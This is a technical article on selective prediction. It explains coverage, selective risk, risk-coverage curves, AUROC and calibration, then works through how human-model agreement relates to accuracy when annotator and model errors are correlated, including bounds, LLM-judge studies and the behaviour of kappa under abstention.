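# Human agreement as a measure of reliability in selective prediction

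## Selective prediction and the uses of human agreement

In selective prediction, a model answers some cases and abstains on the rest. A classifier that reads medical scans may pass the doubtful ones to a radiologist, and a language model may output "I don't know." Abstaining helps only if the answers the model does give are right more often than its answers would be across all cases. Checking this means comparing the answers with a standard, which for most language tasks comes from people: one annotator's label, the majority vote of several annotators, or a person's verdict on a free-text answer. Researchers use agreement with people for several purposes, and an agreement figure that suits one purpose may not suit another.

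### Coverage and selective risk

Selective prediction is older than modern machine learning. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the reject option, for which Chow derived optimal rules in 1970. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to deep networks. In that paper's notation, a selective predictor is a pair $(f, g)$, where $f$ is an ordinary model and $g$ is a rule that returns 1 for "answer" and 0 for "abstain". Usually, $g$ returns 1 when a confidence score, such as the probability the model assigns to its answer, reaches a threshold.

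Coverage is the share of cases the model answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases it answers. If a system faces $N$ cases and gives $C$ right answers and $E$ wrong ones, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+E}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E}{C+E}.$$

In selective prediction, reliability is the probability that an accepted answer is right, which is one minus the selective risk. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) states that a system that always abstains has zero coverage, so its selective risk is undefined.

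Suppose ten answers have confidence scores of 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.83 and 0.80, and the answers at 0.92, 0.85 and 0.80 are wrong.

| Threshold | Answers accepted | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 0.87 | 7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 0.91 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.93 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.00 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.87 lowers both coverage and risk, which is the intended trade. Raising it further to 0.91 removes two right answers and keeps the wrong one, so risk goes back up. Risk falls as the threshold rises only to the extent that the wrong answers rank at the bottom, which the definitions don't guarantee.

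Which row is best depends on the cost of a mistake. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* gives a right answer $1-\tau$ points, a wrong one $-\tau$ and an abstention nothing, so that the average score works out as

$$U_\tau = \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{selective risk} - \tau).$$

The score is positive only when the share of accepted answers that are right exceeds $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.8$, answering everything scores $-0.10$, a threshold of 0.87 scores 0.04, and a threshold of 0.93 scores 0.08 even though it leaves six out of ten questions unanswered.

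On real data, a system can lower its error rate while giving up little coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, that classified 93.5% of validation images correctly. When they set a target risk of 5%, the system answered 96% of the test images, and 4.9% of those answers were wrong. With a 1% target, coverage fell to 79% and the observed error to 0.9%.

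### Ranking: the risk-coverage curve and AUROC

Each threshold gives one point on the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies over its whole range. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes how to construct the curve for a finite dataset of $N$ answers. The answers are sorted by confidence, and the risk is computed on the most confident answer, then on the top two, and so on, so that coverage rises in steps of $1/N$. The average of these $N$ risks is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. For the ten answers above, the AURC is 0.128.

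Confident mistakes add heavily to that average. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that each error enters the area with weight $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of cases whose confidence is no higher than the error's. In the small example, using the paper's finite-sample version of the weight, the mistake at 0.92 adds more than eight times as much to the area as the mistake at 0.80. The mistake at 0.92 is in the accepted set at six of the ten coverage levels, and it adds most to the risk when that set is small.

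AURC also depends on both how often the model is wrong and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. With three errors in ten answers, even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of 0.065. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) therefore reports how far the model's AURC exceeds that of an oracle that abstains on every wrong answer before any right one.

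Practitioners often care about a particular part of the curve. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two confidence scores for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. One score was the average log-likelihood of the answer, and the other came from asking the same model to verify its answer. At 80% coverage, the error was 36.9% with log-likelihood and 27.1% with self-verification. The contrast was much greater at a fixed error of 10%, where log-likelihood gave 0.9% coverage and self-verification gave 46.3%. Risk estimates at low coverage can rest on few predictions, and *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting those based on fewer than 50 accepted predictions.

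A model that learned when to abstain during training gives only one point on the risk-coverage curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore adjusts the threshold of the competing confidence-based system until both systems answer the same share of questions, then compares their risks.

The most common way to evaluate a confidence score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that about 60% use it. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores would give 0.5. The ten answers contain seven right and three wrong, which makes 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.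 The right answer has the higher confidence in 17 of those pairs, so AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. AUROC does not depend on the model's overall error rate, so a model that is often wrong can still have an excellent AUROC.

### Calibration

Neither AUROC nor the risk-coverage curve uses the confidence scores as numbers. Both use only their order. Calibration is the property that the numbers themselves are right: among all answers with confidence 0.9, 90% should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat Y$ the model's answer, $Y^*$ the reference label and $p$ the confidence,

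$$\Pr(\hat Y = Y^* \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers usually sort them into bins and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) give the simplest case, in which 90 of the 100 answers with confidence between 0.8 and 1.0 are right. The error is then zero only if the average confidence of the 100 answers is 0.9. The ten answers above also have an average confidence of 0.90, but only 70% of them are right, so with a single bin from 0.8 to 1.0 the ECE is 0.20.

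Halving every score keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.81 and the risk-coverage curve doesn't change, but the average confidence drops to 0.45 and the ECE becomes 0.25. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores preserves the ranking, but most ruin the calibration. Scores can also be calibrated but useless for ranking. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, point out that a predictor that always outputs the base rate is calibrated. A system that gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.7 would have zero ECE but an AUROC of 0.5, and no threshold could separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

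In practice, too, one confidence score can rank verdicts better than another but be less well calibrated. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had language models say which of two summaries is better and counted a verdict as right when it matched the human majority. GPT-4-turbo's own probability, used as the confidence score, had an AUROC of 0.731 and an ECE of 0.196. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a score built from prompted imitations of several individual annotators ranked verdicts slightly less well, with an AUROC of 0.704, but was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.043.

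How much calibration matters depends on who uses the score. A system that sets its threshold on labelled data can work with poorly calibrated scores, and Geifman and El-Yaniv state that they need confidence only to rank predictions. Someone who sets the threshold at 0.9 in the hope of getting 90% of answers right depends completely on calibration, as does a doctor. In an example from Fisch and colleagues, a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" will probably be right, but the 30% risk could change the patient's care. Fisch and colleagues therefore ask for calibration among the accepted cases in particular, which a selection rule can improve or worsen.

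### Two kinds of agreement, and two meanings of reliability

All of these formulas depend on which answers are right. When the reference label comes from a human, the result is human-model agreement, which is how often a model's output matches that label. Annotator agreement, by contrast, is how often people who label the same item give it the same label. Researchers often report it with a correction for chance, as in Cohen's kappa.

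Zhu, Liang and Zhu (2026), in *Rethinking Correctness for Uncertainty Estimation in Clinical Prediction with Vision-Language Models*, measure agreement between annotators separately from a machine's agreement with their consensus. Two annotators judged 450 model predictions about patients and agreed on 445 of them before any discussion, which indicates how firm the standard is. The team then compared automatic ways of marking the predictions against the annotators' consensus. A language-model judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.962 (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong predictions), which indicates how closely it met that standard. High agreement of one kind does not imply high agreement of the other, since a model could match the majority label on every item of a dataset in which the annotators split 55 to 45 each time.

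The word "reliability" is more confusing, because the annotation literature gives it a different meaning. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, Artstein and Poesio call data reliable if coders can be shown to agree on them. Artstein (2012) illustrates the idea with two thermometers in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*. A mercury thermometer whose repeated readings vary by 0.1°C is more reliable than an infrared one whose readings vary by 0.4°C. Either could still be inaccurate, since a mercury thermometer with a misprinted scale, for example, could read two degrees high every time.

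Repeatability is the clearer name for getting the same label again. If two labels for one item differ and only one label can be correct, at least one is wrong, but matching labels aren't necessarily correct. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) found that a language model can reproduce its labels from run to run and still give a different estimate of how common a category is when the researcher words the task in another defensible way. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), higher sampling temperatures (more randomness in the output) generally made three models less repeatable, but their accuracy did not decline uniformly.

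Agreement between two models warrants the same caution. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two language models' scores for the same material with human scores. The models' scores correlated at 0.531 with each other, but at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the human scores. When two judges share a bias, their agreement partly reflects that bias.

### Four uses of agreement and three tests for a proxy

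Human agreement enters the evaluation of selective prediction in four ways:

- As an estimate of accuracy, when researchers score a model against human labels and report the match rate as the share of right answers, although *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* concedes that with fallible annotators this is really a form of agreement between annotators.
- As the confidence an item deserves, when Baan and colleagues ask a classifier to give a label the same probability as the share of people who choose it.
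- As the quantity a system guarantees, when Jung and colleagues set a threshold so that, with a stated probability, the judge will match the human majority at least as often as the user requires on the cases it decides.
- As the test of an automatic correctness judge, when *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, checks a language model that marks answers right or wrong against human labels on 300 cases and takes its 92.67% accuracy as grounds for trusting it.

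In each case, agreement is a proxy for something harder to observe. Whether it is a good proxy depends on which of three tasks it is used for.

Estimating a rate, for example that 5% of accepted answers are wrong, is the most demanding use in one respect, because the level has to be correct. Ranking systems is less demanding in this respect, because a bias that affects every system equally doesn't change their order. Suppose the reference labels wrongly reject one right answer in ten and never accept a wrong one. A system with 90% accuracy then appears to have 81%, and one with 80% appears to have 72%, so both rates are wrong but the order is correct. But labels that put every system within two points of its true accuracy may be good enough for estimating a rate and still be useless for separating two systems one point apart.

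A confidence threshold relies on right answers ranking above wrong ones, and a proxy can estimate the error rate perfectly while misjudging that ranking. In the ten-answer example, an annotator might make two mistakes, marking the answer at 0.98 wrong and the one at 0.80 right. The apparent error rate is still the true 30%, but the apparent AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.38, which is worse than random. If the annotator instead swaps the verdicts on the neighbouring answers at 0.85 and 0.83, the apparent error rate is again 30%, but the apparent AUROC is 0.86. Both sets of labels match the truth on eight of the ten answers, with one false acceptance and one false rejection each. Zhu and colleagues make the general point that AUROC depends on where in the confidence ranking the disagreements fall, which label agreement does not measure.

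The same gap appeared between real judges. Ilia and Aziz collected human verdicts on answers to factual questions, then replaced them with verdicts from automatic judges. A judge's F1 score against the human verdicts combines the share of right answers it recognises with the share of its "right" verdicts that are correct. Even among judges with high F1 scores, around 0.8 to 0.9, the resulting rankings of seven confidence scores varied considerably in how closely they followed the human-based ranking.

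## What an agreement rate says about accuracy

The share of items on which a model matches human labels is sure to equal the model's accuracy only if the annotators make no mistakes. If they do make mistakes, getting from agreement to accuracy takes two more numbers: how accurate the human labels are, and how often the model and the humans go wrong on the same items. (All of this supposes that each item has one right label.)

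### The agreement identity

Take a task with two possible labels. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $h$ the accuracy of the human reference label, and $A$ the share of items on which the two match. They match when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong label to give. With independent errors these shares would be $ah$ and $(1-a)(1-h)$. Let $c$ be the covariance of the errors, which is the amount by which joint mistakes exceed that expectation:

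$$c = \Pr(\text{both wrong}) - (1-a)(1-h).$$

Since $a$ and $h$ fix how many mistakes each side makes in total, every extra item that both get wrong leaves one extra item that both get right. The share that both get right is therefore $ah + c$, and

$$A = ah + (1-a)(1-h) + 2c.$$

Solving for the model's accuracy gives

$$a = \frac{A + h - 1 - 2c}{2h - 1}.$$

Suppose a model agrees with human labels on 82% of items and the labels are 90% accurate. If the errors are independent, the model's accuracy is $0.72/0.8$, or 90%. If the errors are correlated, with $c = 0.03$, it is $0.66/0.8$, or 82.5%. Each row below assumes the same 82% agreement and 90% label accuracy.

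| $c$ | Both right | Only model right | Only human right | Both wrong | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.008 | 82% | 10% | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| 0 | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| 0.03 | 77.25% | 5.25% | 12.75% | 4.75% | 82.5% |
| 0.072 | 72% | 0% | 18% | 10% | 72% |

Even with a covariance as small as 0.03, the model is wrong on 47.5% of the items that the humans get wrong and on only 14% of the rest. The correlation between the two sets of errors is 0.26.

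In the formula, $h$ is the accuracy of the reference label, which may be higher than that of any one annotator. A majority vote of three annotators who are each 90% accurate, with independent errors, is right 97.2% of the time. Against that reference, 82% agreement and $c = 0$ imply a model accuracy of 83.9%. As $h$ falls toward 0.5, the denominator shrinks and the estimate becomes more sensitive to errors in the measured agreement. A one-point error moves the estimate by 1.25 points at $h = 0.9$ and by five points at $h = 0.6$. At $h = 0.5$, agreement carries no information about the model.

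To estimate selective risk, all of these quantities must be measured on the accepted answers. Human accuracy on the whole dataset may differ from human accuracy on those answers, because the items a model answers with high confidence may also be easier for people, or may be the ones where people and the model make the same mistake.

### Bounds that need no independence

Someone who knows $A$ and $h$ but not $c$ can still limit $a$. Consider three statements about an item: the model is right, the human is right, and the two match. If any two are true, so is the third. The share of items on which two statements hold together is at least the sum of their separate shares minus one, and it can't exceed the share for the remaining statement. Hence

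$$A + h - 1 \le a, \qquad a + h - 1 \le A, \qquad a + A - 1 \le h.$$

With two labels, at least one statement is always true, since a model and a human who are both wrong must match. So $a + h + A \ge 1$ as well. Together these give

$$|A + h - 1| \;\le\; a \;\le\; 1 - |A - h|.$$

In the example, accuracy could be from 72% to 92%, the values in the two extreme rows of the table. If those items were the answers a system had accepted, its selective risk could be from 8% to 28%.

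When $A + h$ is above 1, the width of the range is twice the smaller of $1-A$ and $1-h$, so the range is narrower when agreement is high and the labels are accurate. With $A = 0.97$ and $h = 0.98$, accuracy lies between 95% and 99%. That range is narrow for accuracy, but the corresponding selective risk varies fivefold, from 1% to 5%. Assuming independence gives a risk of 1.04%, close to the lowest possible value. In the first example, the independent estimate of 90% accuracy is also near the top of its range. An estimate that assumes independence can therefore overstate accuracy by much more than it can understate it.

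### When the worse model agrees more

Choosing between models by their agreement with humans can favor the less accurate one. If the humans are 90% accurate, a perfect model agrees with them 90% of the time, while a model that copies every human label, mistakes included, agrees 100% of the time but is only 90% accurate. The covariance between the copying model's errors and the human errors is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, the largest possible at that accuracy.

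This can happen even when copying is partial. At $h = 0.9$, a five-point lead in accuracy raises agreement by four points, but a covariance only 0.02 higher in the less accurate model cancels that gain.

A form of the comparison that works for any number of labels comes from Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*. Items on which the human label is right add equally to accuracy and to agreement, so only the humans' mistakes can separate the two:

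$$a - A = \Pr(\text{model right, human wrong}) - \Pr(\text{model repeats the human's mistake}).$$

The agreement rate is lower than the model's accuracy if the model corrects human mistakes more often than it repeats them, and higher if it repeats them more often.

Forty-five vision models had to name the object in each of 80 black silhouettes, choosing from 16 categories. The human reference for each silhouette was the most common answer among ten observers. Claude Opus 4.6 named 62 silhouettes correctly and matched the human answer on 65, while Claude Sonnet 5 named 66 correctly but matched the human answer on only 57. Accuracy and agreement with humans can therefore rank real models in opposite orders, though a gap of four correct answers is too small to settle which of these two models recognises silhouettes better.

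### More than two labels

With three or more labels, two raters can both be wrong and still disagree. Let $s$ be the share of joint mistakes in which they give the same wrong label. Then

$$A = ah + c + s\,\bigl[(1-a)(1-h) + c\bigr],$$

which becomes the two-label identity when $s = 1$. In the running example with $c = 0.03$, the model's accuracy is 82.5% if joint mistakes always coincide and 87.8% if they never do. The bounds survive with one change. All three statements can now be false at once, so the lower bound becomes $A + h - 1$ or zero, whichever is larger.

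Shared errors in these tasks therefore involve both a tendency to fail on the same items and a tendency to give the same wrong answer on them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures the second tendency as how often two language models agree when both are wrong. This rate was substantially higher for models that were individually accurate and for models that shared a developer or base architecture.

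*A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection* compares a radiologist's tumour staging with an AI system's, using pathology as the outside standard. The two gave the same stage for 35 patients (76.1% of the cases), and pathology confirmed 33 of those stages. The radiologist made eight errors and the system nine. If those counts cover the same 46 patients, both were wrong on four, including two where they gave the same wrong stage. The agreement rate was then lower than the accuracy of either the radiologist (83%) or the system (80%). A hospital that accepted only the matching stages would have had 76% coverage and a selective risk of 5.7%, though two errors are too few to estimate that risk well.

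### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

In the medical example, pathology supplied the true labels. Usually these are unavailable, so neither $h$ nor $a$ is known. Annotator agreement seems to offer a way to estimate accuracy without them. If two annotators are equally accurate and err independently on a two-label task, an 82% agreement rate implies that each is 90% accurate, since $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$.

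Latent-class models extend this reasoning to raters of unequal skill. In the best known of them, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, every item has a hidden true label, and each rater has a table of probabilities for giving each label when a particular one is true. The crucial assumption is that, once the true label is fixed, the raters' labels are independent. The probability of seeing labels $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$ on an item is then

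$$\Pr(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K) = \sum_t \pi_t \prod_{i=1}^{K} \theta^{(i)}_{t\,\ell_i},$$

where $\pi_t$ is how common true label $t$ is and $\theta^{(i)}_{t\ell}$ is the probability that rater $i$ gives label $\ell$ when $t$ is true. Fitting usually starts from the majority vote as a guess at the truth. Each rater's error rates follow from that guess. Those rates then give more weight to the better raters, which yields a revised guess, and the two steps alternate until the numbers settle.

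The simplest case shows how this can work without an answer key. Suppose there are two labels and each rater is equally accurate on both. For independent raters $i$ and $j$,

$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1).$$

Three raters give three such equations in three unknowns. If the raters all do better than chance,

$$2a_1 - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}}.$$

Agreement rates of 82%, 74% and 74% yield accuracies of 90%, 90% and 80%.

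The method fails when raters share errors, because it counts agreement beyond chance as evidence of accuracy. Suppose two raters always give identical labels and are 80% accurate, while a third errs independently and is 90% accurate. The identical pair agree 100% of the time, and each agrees with the third rater 74% of the time. The formula then estimates an accuracy of 100% for each of the pair and 74% for the third rater, who is actually the most accurate. Partly shared errors also distort the estimates, but less visibly. Three raters who are each 80% accurate, with errors that correlate at 0.4, agree 80.8% of the time in every pairing, and the formula estimates that each is 89% accurate. This mistake can't be detected from the pairwise rates, since three independent raters with 89% accuracy would produce the same ones.

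A more cautious approach is to only bound accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves that when there are many annotators, their average accuracy is at most roughly the square root of their average pairwise agreement, so 82% agreement means an average accuracy of at most about 90.6%. The proof assumes that an annotator is at least as likely to be right on items that another annotator gets right as on items overall. Positively correlated errors satisfy this assumption, so the bound still holds but is looser.

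Their lower bound for the model fails more easily. A model's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the human reference, provided that, where the reference is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true label than any particular wrong one. With two labels, the model has to correct more than half of the reference's mistakes. In the running example with $c = 0.03$, it corrects 52.5% of them, so the bound just holds, with 82% agreement and 82.5% accuracy. A model that repeats most human mistakes breaks the condition. Xu and colleagues certify a model as better than the average annotator when its lower bound exceeds the upper bound for the annotators. Several models passed on sentiment classification and textual inference, but their certificates depend on the assumption about shared errors.

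### How many errors language-model judges share

Many recent measurements of shared errors concern language models that act as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built a panel of ten preference judges, which say which of two responses is better. The ten were five open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt. On 1,133 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with trusted labels, the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.21. To express what this costs, they use an effective number of judges,

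$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation. For ten judges it comes to about 3.5. This means that the panel's average error rate varies as much as that of 3.5 independent judges would. It doesn't predict how accurate the majority vote is.

The loss can change a study's conclusion. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs from one part of the benchmark and tested whether the judges significantly favoured the better responses. The result was significant in 79% of the draws when every vote counted as a separate observation, but in 52% when each pair counted as one.

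Better judges shared more of their remaining errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were 91–93% accurate on 400 of the pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If three judges were each 92% accurate and their errors had that correlation, any two would agree on about 93.5% of pairs. The three-rater formula would then put their accuracy near 97%, which implies less than half their true error rate. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07, so the overlap depends heavily on which raters are paired.

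Judges can also agree closely with each other while predicting outcomes little better than chance. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) showed multimodal models screenshots of two versions of a web page and asked them to predict which had won a real A/B test, a randomised experiment on live visitors whose outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Over 159 tests, two Gemini models agreed with each other at 0.74, and the same model under two different prompts agreed with itself at 0.88, but their agreement with the actual winners was about 0.2. In a later run, all 31 unanimous predictions that overlapped with an earlier run were the same as before, but the run's 33 unanimous predictions matched the outcomes slightly less well than chance.

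People also agreed with one another without being accurate. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years of experience in A/B testing each judged 50 of the tests. They agreed at a kappa of 0.53 but were right only 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. Any estimate of their accuracy based on that agreement would have been far too high. Because $h$ in the identity was close to one half, a model's agreement with these experts could not be used to estimate the model's accuracy.

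Dooskin works for the company that sells the judge, although a vendor has little to gain from results this unflattering. The sample of 50 tests also leaves wide uncertainty about the experts. His claim that the model and human curators share folk wisdom has weaker support. He bases it on the judge's higher agreement with all the catalogue's labels (0.14) than with those from statistically significant tests (0.11), but the intervals around those figures overlap almost entirely. He does not report how well the judge agreed with the fifteen experts.

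When automatic judges agree with each other more than with people, the result is harder to interpret without an outcome, such as a test winner, to check them against. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found this pattern across two kinds of judge that grade work against a rubric. It lists several possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading, conventions that the rubric never stated and disagreement among the human raters. Its data can't separate these causes, so the lower agreement with people could come from errors by the judges or from faults in the human labels.

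### Errors that humans and models share

The identity applies to any two raters, so shared errors also inflate agreement when one of the raters is a person. But the numbers for judges don't carry over to people, because language models share much of their training, which could make their errors overlap more than a human's and a model's would.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model answers on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deception and recognising unsafe plans, and each human answer was the most common answer among three raters. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

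*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides a second measurement. The human majority was right on 49.9% of test items and GPT-5-mini on 68.9%. Only the humans were right on 8.9%. If all three figures refer to the same items, the rest of the breakdown can be calculated from them.

| | Both right | Only humans right | Only model right | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | $c$ |
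|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters and Sonnet | 49.8% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 22.0% | 13.0% | 0.09 |
| Human majority and GPT-5-mini | 41.0% | 8.9% | 27.9% | 22.2% | 15.6% | 0.07 |

Both covariances are at least twice the 0.03 that lowered the estimate in the worked case from 90% to 82.5%. Sonnet was wrong 59% of the time when the human raters were wrong and 20% of the time when they were right. With a correlation of 0.41, the worked case (82% agreement, 90% human accuracy, two labels) gives a model accuracy of about 77%.

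That figure is only an illustration, because these items are unusual. Shi and colleagues admitted only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. Pooling datasets of different difficulty also produces correlated errors, even if errors are independent within each dataset. In addition, they required only 90% accuracy in the answer keys. When a key is wrong and both the humans and the model give the true answer, the item counts as a shared mistake. An easier task with cleaner labels could have a much smaller covariance.

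Other evidence supports this but can't go into the formula directly. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that errors in human and language-model forecasts were positively correlated. Prompts that told the model to look for factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 142 people and 46 language models on everyday cause and effect. Both groups did well on questions about soup on a stove that someone turns on, but often failed to predict that soup on a table gets colder. Average scores for each type of question correlated at 0.89 between people and the model that best fitted their data. Errors on single items would probably correlate less, because this figure compares averages.

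Humans and AI don't always fail on the same cases. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, most readers failed on 6 of 30 cases and the AI did poorly on 7, with only one case in common. If the errors were independent, the expected number in common would be 1.4. Thirty cases are too few to establish independence, but they show no sign of the overlap that Shi and colleagues found.

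The evidence is less clear on whether more accurate models share fewer errors with people. Studdiford and Lupyan's most accurate models scored 87–90%, compared with 71% for people, and followed human responses less closely. In the silhouette experiment, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the observers, and 30 of those 34 shared errors with people less than people did with one another. Athreya and Malladi measured this overlap with error consistency, which is kappa applied to whether each answer is right or wrong. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for vision models and humans on distorted images. But any decline in error consistency as models become more accurate is partly arithmetic. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that the measure can't be high for two classifiers whose accuracies differ substantially, because the more accurate one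 makes too few errors to share.

Annotators who see a model's output while they label may share far more of its errors. Shi and colleagues also had raters choose among three candidate answers written by Sonnet. With this assistance, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on questions it got right. Their overall accuracy went from 62.5% to 61.7%, and Sonnet's benchmark answers were the same in both comparisons. But the share of items on which humans and model were both right or both wrong rose from 72% to about 82%. On a two-label task, that would be a ten-point rise in agreement with no gain in accuracy for either. The comparison is observational, so the assistance may not explain all of the change.

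Checking disagreements by hand doesn't reveal shared errors either. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined 46 records on which GPT-4o or o3-mini had differed from the annotators. Many of the differences turned out to be annotator mistakes, and crediting the models for those would put GPT-4o at 91% and o3-mini at 87.5%. The study calls that conclusion premature, because the annotators may also have erred where the models agreed with them. In the worked case with $c = 0.03$, correcting every disagreement would raise the model's score from 82% to 87.25%, which is further from its true accuracy of 82.5%. The 4.75-point gap between the corrected score and the true accuracy comes from items that both the model and the annotators got wrong, and only checking a sample of the agreements can find them.

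## Choosing the agreement statistic, the raters and the sample

An agreement rate is hard to interpret because of shared errors and because it depends on how common each label is. If 94% of scans are clear, a model that calls every scan clear matches an accurate radiologist on 94% of them without using the images. Researchers therefore often report a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. But the correction behaves oddly once a model abstains, and it can't make up for poorly chosen raters or too few labels.

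### Kappa and its relatives

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $A$ with the agreement $A_e$ that two raters would reach if each kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels independently:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_e}{1 - A_e}, \qquad A_e = \sum_k p_k q_k.$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of items that the first and second rater label $k$. Kappa is negative when the raters agree less often than they would by chance.

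Krippendorff's alpha computes its chance term from the pooled labels of all raters, and it handles missing labels, more than two raters and ordered scales. Gwet's AC1 uses a chance term that shrinks when one label dominates. With two labels, that term is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of positive labels. Rank correlation, such as Spearman's or Kendall's, has no chance term and measures only how similarly two raters order the items.

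A judge that scores every summary one point higher than a person does has a rank correlation of 1 with that person, although the two never give the same score. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a milder example from real scores. It compares expert ratings of 1,600 summaries with those of G-Eval, a scoring method that uses a language model. For relevance, the same ratings gave a Spearman's correlation of 0.53, which many readers would call moderate, and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, which they would reject.

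With only two labels, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal, as Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) show in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*. Reporting more than one of them therefore adds no evidence. Kappa equals this shared value when both raters use the positive label equally often, and is otherwise closer to zero. For example, if a person accepts half of a set of answers and a judge accepts 30% of the set, all of which the person also accepted, phi is 0.65 and kappa is 0.60. The two differ because the judge accepts fewer answers than the person.

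Neither phi nor kappa shows the direction of the mismatch. Both would be the same if the judge accepted half and the person 30%, instead of the reverse. The direction matters a lot for a selective system, because a lenient judge leaves wrong answers undetected among the accepted ones, whereas a strict judge makes the system look worse than it is. Telling the two apart requires the counts in the table of verdicts, or precision and recall.

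### What abstention does to kappa

Suppose a model and a radiologist label the same 1,000 scans. Each labels half of them positive, and they agree on 85%. The model is most confident about negative scans, so when it answers only 400 of the 1,000, nearly all of those are negative.

| | Both negative | Both positive | Only model positive | Only radiologist positive | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
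| All 1,000 scans | 425 | 425 | 75 | 75 | 85% | 0.70 |
| 400 accepted | 364 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 93% | 0.33 |
| 600 withheld | 61 | 417 | 63 | 59 | 80% | 0.37 |

Agreement rises from 85% to 93% on the accepted scans, as intended, but kappa falls by more than half. The model labels 5% of those scans positive and the radiologist labels 6% positive, so chance agreement is $0.05 \times 0.06 + 0.95 \times 0.94$, or 89.6%. Kappa is then $0.034/0.104$, or about 0.33.

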